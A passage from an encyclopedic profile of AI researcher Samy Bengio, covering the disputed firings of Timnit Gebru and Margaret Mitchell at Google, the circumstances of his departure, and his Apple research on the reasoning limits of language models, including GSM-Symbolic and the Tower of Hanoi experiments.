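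Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes an email to staff in which Dean said that she had set conditions for staying and that Google would "accept and respect her decision to resign". Gebru says that she never agreed to leave and that Google fired her. The two sides agree on most of the facts. She had threatened to leave at a later date if Google refused her terms, but Google ended her employment at once, and Kacholia gave her conduct as one of the reasons. That is much closer to a dismissal than to a resignation.

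Dean also defended the decision on the paper. He said its authors had submitted it without waiting for feedback from Google's reviewers and had ignored research on making language models less biased and more energy-efficient. At a staff meeting in February, he added that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Gebru stood by the citation. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google had applied its rule on review times unevenly. The conference accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right about the energy figures, authors usually address such complaints by revising, as many AI researchers pointed out to Simonite, and Gebru had asked for a chance to do that.

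### Bengio's Facebook post

Bengio publicly took Gebru's side. "I stand by you, Timnit," he wrote on Facebook in December, in a post quoted by NBC Boston. He said he also supported the rest of his team, and that they were as stunned as he was. In another part of the post, quoted by Goforth in *Another Google AI scientist has resigned following colleagues' high-profile ousters*, Bengio called himself "a strong supporter of her scientific work".

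He also complained that Google had removed someone he managed without consulting him. He must have meant the dismissal itself, since he had known about the dispute over the paper for at least several days and had read out the list of objections. The complaint was still serious, because he was publicly criticising a decision in which his own manager, Kacholia, had bypassed him.

The team made the same complaint in a list of demands it sent to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 16 December. Its members wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of management because, they alleged, she had excluded Gebru's boss from the decision, according to Dastin and Dave (2020), in *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. They also asked Google to rehire Gebru at a higher level, stop describing her exit as a resignation and promise not to punish her supporters. They wanted Dean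 to apologize too, according to WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020). By then, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed an open letter of protest.

### The reorganisation and Mitchell's dismissal

On 18 February 2021 Google put the Ethical AI team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, who would report directly to Dean. The change ended Kacholia's oversight of the team, as its members had demanded, but it also ended Bengio's, though they had wanted him kept informed and involved. Alex Hanna, who had sent the demands on the team's behalf, called the news "a betrayal" and said Google had acted behind the team's back, according to Business Today (2021).

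At a staff meeting the next day, Croak said the reason was that Google wanted management that could focus fully on this area, which had been just a small part of what Bengio was supporting. The team was indeed small, a dozen people among hundreds. Croak managed ten teams, but they all worked on related subjects, such as racial bias in algorithms and technology for people with disabilities.

Her explanation is probably incomplete, though. The team had been the same small part of Bengio's job for more than two years, and Google had not moved it. The change came after eleven weeks of turmoil, and Fortune described it as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on AI ethics. There is no evidence that Google meant to punish Bengio for his Facebook post. But he had lost the team he had publicly defended, and Grant and colleagues wrote that the reorganisation cut his responsibilities.

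Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, the day after it announced the reorganisation. It had locked her out of its systems in January, after she ran an automated search of her emails for signs that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell said she had acted "to raise concerns about race & gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

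These accounts are compatible. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had sent emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other addresses. Copying them could have broken Google's rules whatever her reasons were. The disagreement is over how sensitive the files were and whether Google would have fired a less critical employee for the same thing, and the public evidence doesn't settle either point.

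On the same day, Google told staff that its review of Gebru's exit was over. Dean conceded that the company should have handled her exit "with more sensitivity", and Google said it would take workforce diversity into account when assessing executives. It declined to share the review's findings.

### Did he resign in protest?

Bengio announced his resignation to his team on 6 April 2021, just under seven weeks after the reorganisation. His last day was 28 April. "This is one of the most difficult emails I can think of sending," he wrote, and said he was leaving "to pursue other exciting opportunities". He did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. The closest he came was a line about how hard and important it is to organise a large team to promote long-term research, "exploration, rigor, diversity and inclusion".

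Gebru connected his departure with hers, tweeting that the news reminded her "how easy it is to destroy something & how hard it is to build it". Some journalists went further. Tech Newsday's *Former Google Al Researcher Joins Apple's Team* (2021) counts him among the experts who "left Google in protest", and Input wrote that after his public support for Gebru it was "only a matter of time" before he left.

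The best evidence for a connection is the Reuters report of 6 April, in which unnamed people familiar with the matter said that the firings had influenced his decision. This is credible because it fits his Facebook post and the timing, but Reuters does not say how many people it spoke to or how they knew, and "influenced" does not rule out other reasons. Two possible reasons are that he had just lost part of his job and that he was still working under Kacholia, if she was still his manager after February (Grant and colleagues call her his "then-manager" in November).

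The "other exciting opportunities" were also real. On 3 May, five days after he left, Apple said it had hired him to work under John Giannandrea, a former colleague from Google. Nobody has reported when the two began to talk. If they started before December, the firings may only have made an attractive offer easier to accept, but if they started after February, he may have looked for a job because of the firings.

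Others who left Google over Gebru's treatment said so publicly, including David Baker, a director who had been there for sixteen years. Bengio did not, and he did not answer requests for comment from Reuters in April or May, or several from Bloomberg. His silence is weak evidence that Gebru's treatment was not a motive, because senior people often leave politely to spare the colleagues who stay or to avoid a quarrel with a former employer.

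He does not appear to have explained his departure since. In a talk for Cohere For AI's *Fireside Chat* (2022), he argued that exploratory research needs "people who themselves are diverse", because they will come up with different ideas. He had expressed the same view in his farewell email, and Gebru and Mitchell shared it, but the remark does not explain why he left. His biography on the EPFL website only lists the job at Apple after the one at Google.

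The claim that he resigned in protest goes beyond the evidence. He protested on Facebook in December, while still a manager at Google. Four months later he resigned and gave a different reason, and only anonymous sources link the two. The firings probably played a part in his decision, but the public record doesn't show whether he would have stayed without them.

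## What has he led and published at Apple?

Apple hired Bengio in May 2021 to work under John Giannandrea, its senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, but would not describe the job. Two unnamed people said he would lead a new AI research unit, according to Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021). EPFL, which made him an adjunct professor in December 2024, gives his title at Apple as senior director of machine learning research.

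The management above him has since changed. On 1 December 2025, Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya, who came from Microsoft after 16 years at Google, took over machine learning research, Apple's foundation models, and AI safety and evaluation. He reports to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software. Bengio's group presumably came under Subramanya, though the announcement does not mention Bengio. There is no sign that Bengio has left. He is not among the four departing researchers named in Bloomberg Law's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026), and EPFL's undated page still lists him at Apple.

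His research is separate from the models in Apple's products. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion weights that ran on the user's device, and a server model. Simon (2026) reports in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that the larger of the two current on-device models has 20 billion weights, and that Apple says it was "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The pressure on Apple to do better in AI seems to be mostly about products. In November 2026 its chief executive reportedly pressed Federighi for a more ambitious plan, according to Levytam (2026) in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*.

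Bengio's best-known papers from his years at Apple are about how well language models reason. The experiments use other companies' models or small networks trained from scratch.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied which tasks a Transformer can learn from examples. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Emmanuel Abbe works at both EPFL and Apple. (The five authors are in alphabetical order, so Bengio's second place does not indicate how much he contributed.)

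Theorists had shown that large enough Transformers can compute a very wide range of functions. But this only means that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent still has to find them. Abbe and colleagues wanted a measure of when gradient descent can find those weights.

Their measure, the globality degree, is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a useful hint about the answer. The count of how often each token occurs in the input comes free. For an input $X$ of $n$ tokens with answer $Y$, it is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

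$$I\big(X[S],\ \hat{P}_X;\ Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X[S]$ means the tokens at those positions and $\hat{P}_X$ the token counts. $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing these things reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The threshold excludes hints that become vanishingly faint as inputs get longer.

In the main example, $2n$ points form either one ring or two separate rings of $n$ points each. The network receives the links as a shuffled list and has to determine whether two marked points are connected. The marked points are either on opposite sides of the single ring or in different rings.

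With $n = 3$, the choice is between a hexagon and two triangles. Any two links form at most an open chain of three points, which could belong to either figure. Seeing that a triangle has closed takes at least three links. In general, any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$ and rises with the size of the puzzle.

A small Transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn this task for $n = 7$ or more in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. The researchers conjecture that a standard Transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that training fails on a variant with three rings, but the general claim remains unproven.

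One way around the barrier is a scratchpad, where the network writes intermediate steps before its answer. According to a second conjecture, with a similar proof for the three-ring variant, extra room to write does not help by itself. The network also needs training on what to write. For the rings, it can learn to start at one marked point and follow the links. Suppose the links are

$$a \to x,\quad n \to y,\quad q \to a,\quad t \to n,\quad y \to t,\quad x \to q$$

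and the question is whether $a$ connects to $t$. The scratchpad goes $a, x, q, a$. It is back at the start without having reached $t$, so the answer is no. Each step only requires finding one link, which makes it easy to learn.

But a network trained this way also picked up the number of steps. After training on walks of six steps, it failed on walks of twelve. The inductive scratchpad fixes this by hiding all the earlier steps except the latest one. If $Q$ is the question and $s[i]$ the state after step $i$, the network learns a single function $g$ and applies it repeatedly:

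$$s[i+1] = g\big(Q,\ s[i]\big)$$

To write the step after $q$, the network uses only the list of links and $q$, just as it would in a longer walk. With this change, it could handle the twelve-step walks. The same idea let networks trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits add numbers of 18 digits. Another version went from 4 digits to 26, but needed a less natural way of writing the sums.

The method is limited because a person has to know the right steps in advance and write training examples that contain them. The experiments also don't show how far the barrier affects commercial models, which have trained on huge amounts of text that includes worked solutions.

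### A school problem with new numbers

Two later papers tested such models directly. Iman Mirzadeh of Apple led the first, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. It starts from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems. Since the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh's team turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

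In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$. If he picks $x$ on Friday and $y$ on Saturday, the total is always $x + y + 2x$. A new version might have Mia pick 30 plums, then 41, then twice 30, for a total of 131. Anyone who understands the first problem can solve the second.

The researchers then added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer of 190. But OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

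They also made problems harder by adding clauses that change the answer. If a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, an hour-long call costs \$31. One extra clause lowers the rate to \$0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to \$24. A second takes 25% off bills above \$10, which brings it to \$18.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

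| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered scores fairly little. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models got worse, but on the same 100 problems GPT-4o hardly changed and o1-mini improved slightly. Even the larger drops are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared scores on the 50 new sets with the original score as if the original were exact, and Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that it also comes from a sample of questions. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points either way, more than the 4.3 points that Phi-3-mini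 lost. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their result is not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they defend their own test.

The drops from adding irrelevant clauses, however, are far too large to be chance. First showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause often did not help. But some of the clauses are ambiguous. In one problem, the model must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer leaves out the donations, but a person might well wonder why the question includes them.

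Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitated steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The smaller models' results fit this explanation well. The results for o1-preview are harder to reconcile with it, because that model did about as well with two more relevant clauses as without them.

### Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

By 2025 reasoning models did well on much harder maths, possibly because the questions had leaked. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though people did better on the 2025 one. The older questions may have been in the models' training data.

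In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore used puzzles, which they could make harder without changing the rules. Bengio was one of the six authors, and Parshin Shojaee was an intern at Apple. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never go on top of a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, one first moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then the largest disc, and then the $n-1$ discs on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves,

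$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and at least 1,023 with ten. The other puzzles involved swapping the positions of two sets of checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting people across a river.

Models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers compared two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek-R1, with their ordinary counterparts. They found three regimes:

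- On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models pulled ahead.
- On hard puzzles, both kinds fell to almost zero.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also started writing fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how much extra computation can help such models.

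Critics soon objected. One was Lawsen (2025), who credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One complaint was that long solutions would not fit within the output limit. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and 64,000 are enough for twelve. Lawsen therefore argued that models stop before reaching the output limit, and cited an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

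In an appendix to the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. With eight discs it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten it was typically within the first 100 of 1,023. This is a good answer, because running out of room or cutting the list short would explain missing moves but not illegal ones.

Lawsen was right about the river puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet the original paper counted those cases as failures. The revised version drops them, with a roundabout explanation that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size. The correction has little effect on the main result, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes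 only 11 crossings.

The models were also not allowed to run programs or use other tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs (32,767 moves), and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that tools would defeat the purpose of the test, much as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

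That is reasonable, but Lawsen's test still limits what the Hanoi result shows. The models evidently knew the method but failed to carry it out over hundreds of moves. An experiment in the original paper supports this, since giving models the method in the prompt did not help. When critics suggested that it didn't help only because the models already knew the method, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the less familiar checkers puzzle and got a similar result.

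### Small errors and newer models

Small errors may explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, however many discs there are. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

$$0.99^{31} \approx 73\%, \qquad 0.99^{255} \approx 8\%, \qquad 0.99^{1023} \approx 0.003\%$$

for five, eight and ten discs. This looks like a sudden loss of ability, but the accuracy per move has not changed at all.

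*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disc solution, with the discs labelled in random order so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, but it followed the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable next token. It still failed at eight discs, where it had scored 18.2% with the usual random choice among likely tokens. So the random choice doesn't explain the failure, but errors would still add up, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

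Failures on the river puzzle are harder to explain this way. A model with a 1% error rate per crossing would have a 90% chance of completing 11 crossings, but most models failed. The puzzle requires searching for moves that break no rule, whereas the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple recipe. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are also rare on the web. Their results are therefore better evidence of trouble with unfamiliar puzzles than of a general inability to reason.

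*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models released later in 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and still finds limits as the puzzles grow. Its tests do not include the stronger models that have appeared since.

### Training models to reason better

Bengio has also worked on remedies, co-writing two papers on training methods that appeared at ICLR in 2026. One method, AbstRaL, addresses the weakness that GSM-Symbolic exposed. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results, to teach models to restate a problem in symbols before solving it. In the kiwi problem, that means finding $x + y + 2x$ before putting in the numbers. New names and numbers then make little difference, and irrelevant clauses are left out of the formula. The method made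 models more robust to such changes.

The other paper is about gradually revealing less of a rationale, or worked solution, as a model learns. If a problem needs many correct steps, a model starting from nothing may never reach the answer, and so never get a reward to learn from. The method gives the model the first part of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing the rest. As the model improves on a problem, it sees less of that solution, until it needs none. This is a compromise between the two kinds of scratchpad that caused trouble in the work with Abbe, where networks got either no guidance on what to write or a full set of steps to copy.

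These papers all have several authors, so their conclusions are not necessarily Bengio's own. His EPFL profile lists reasoning among his recent interests but does not give his views on how capable language models are or on existential risk from AI.
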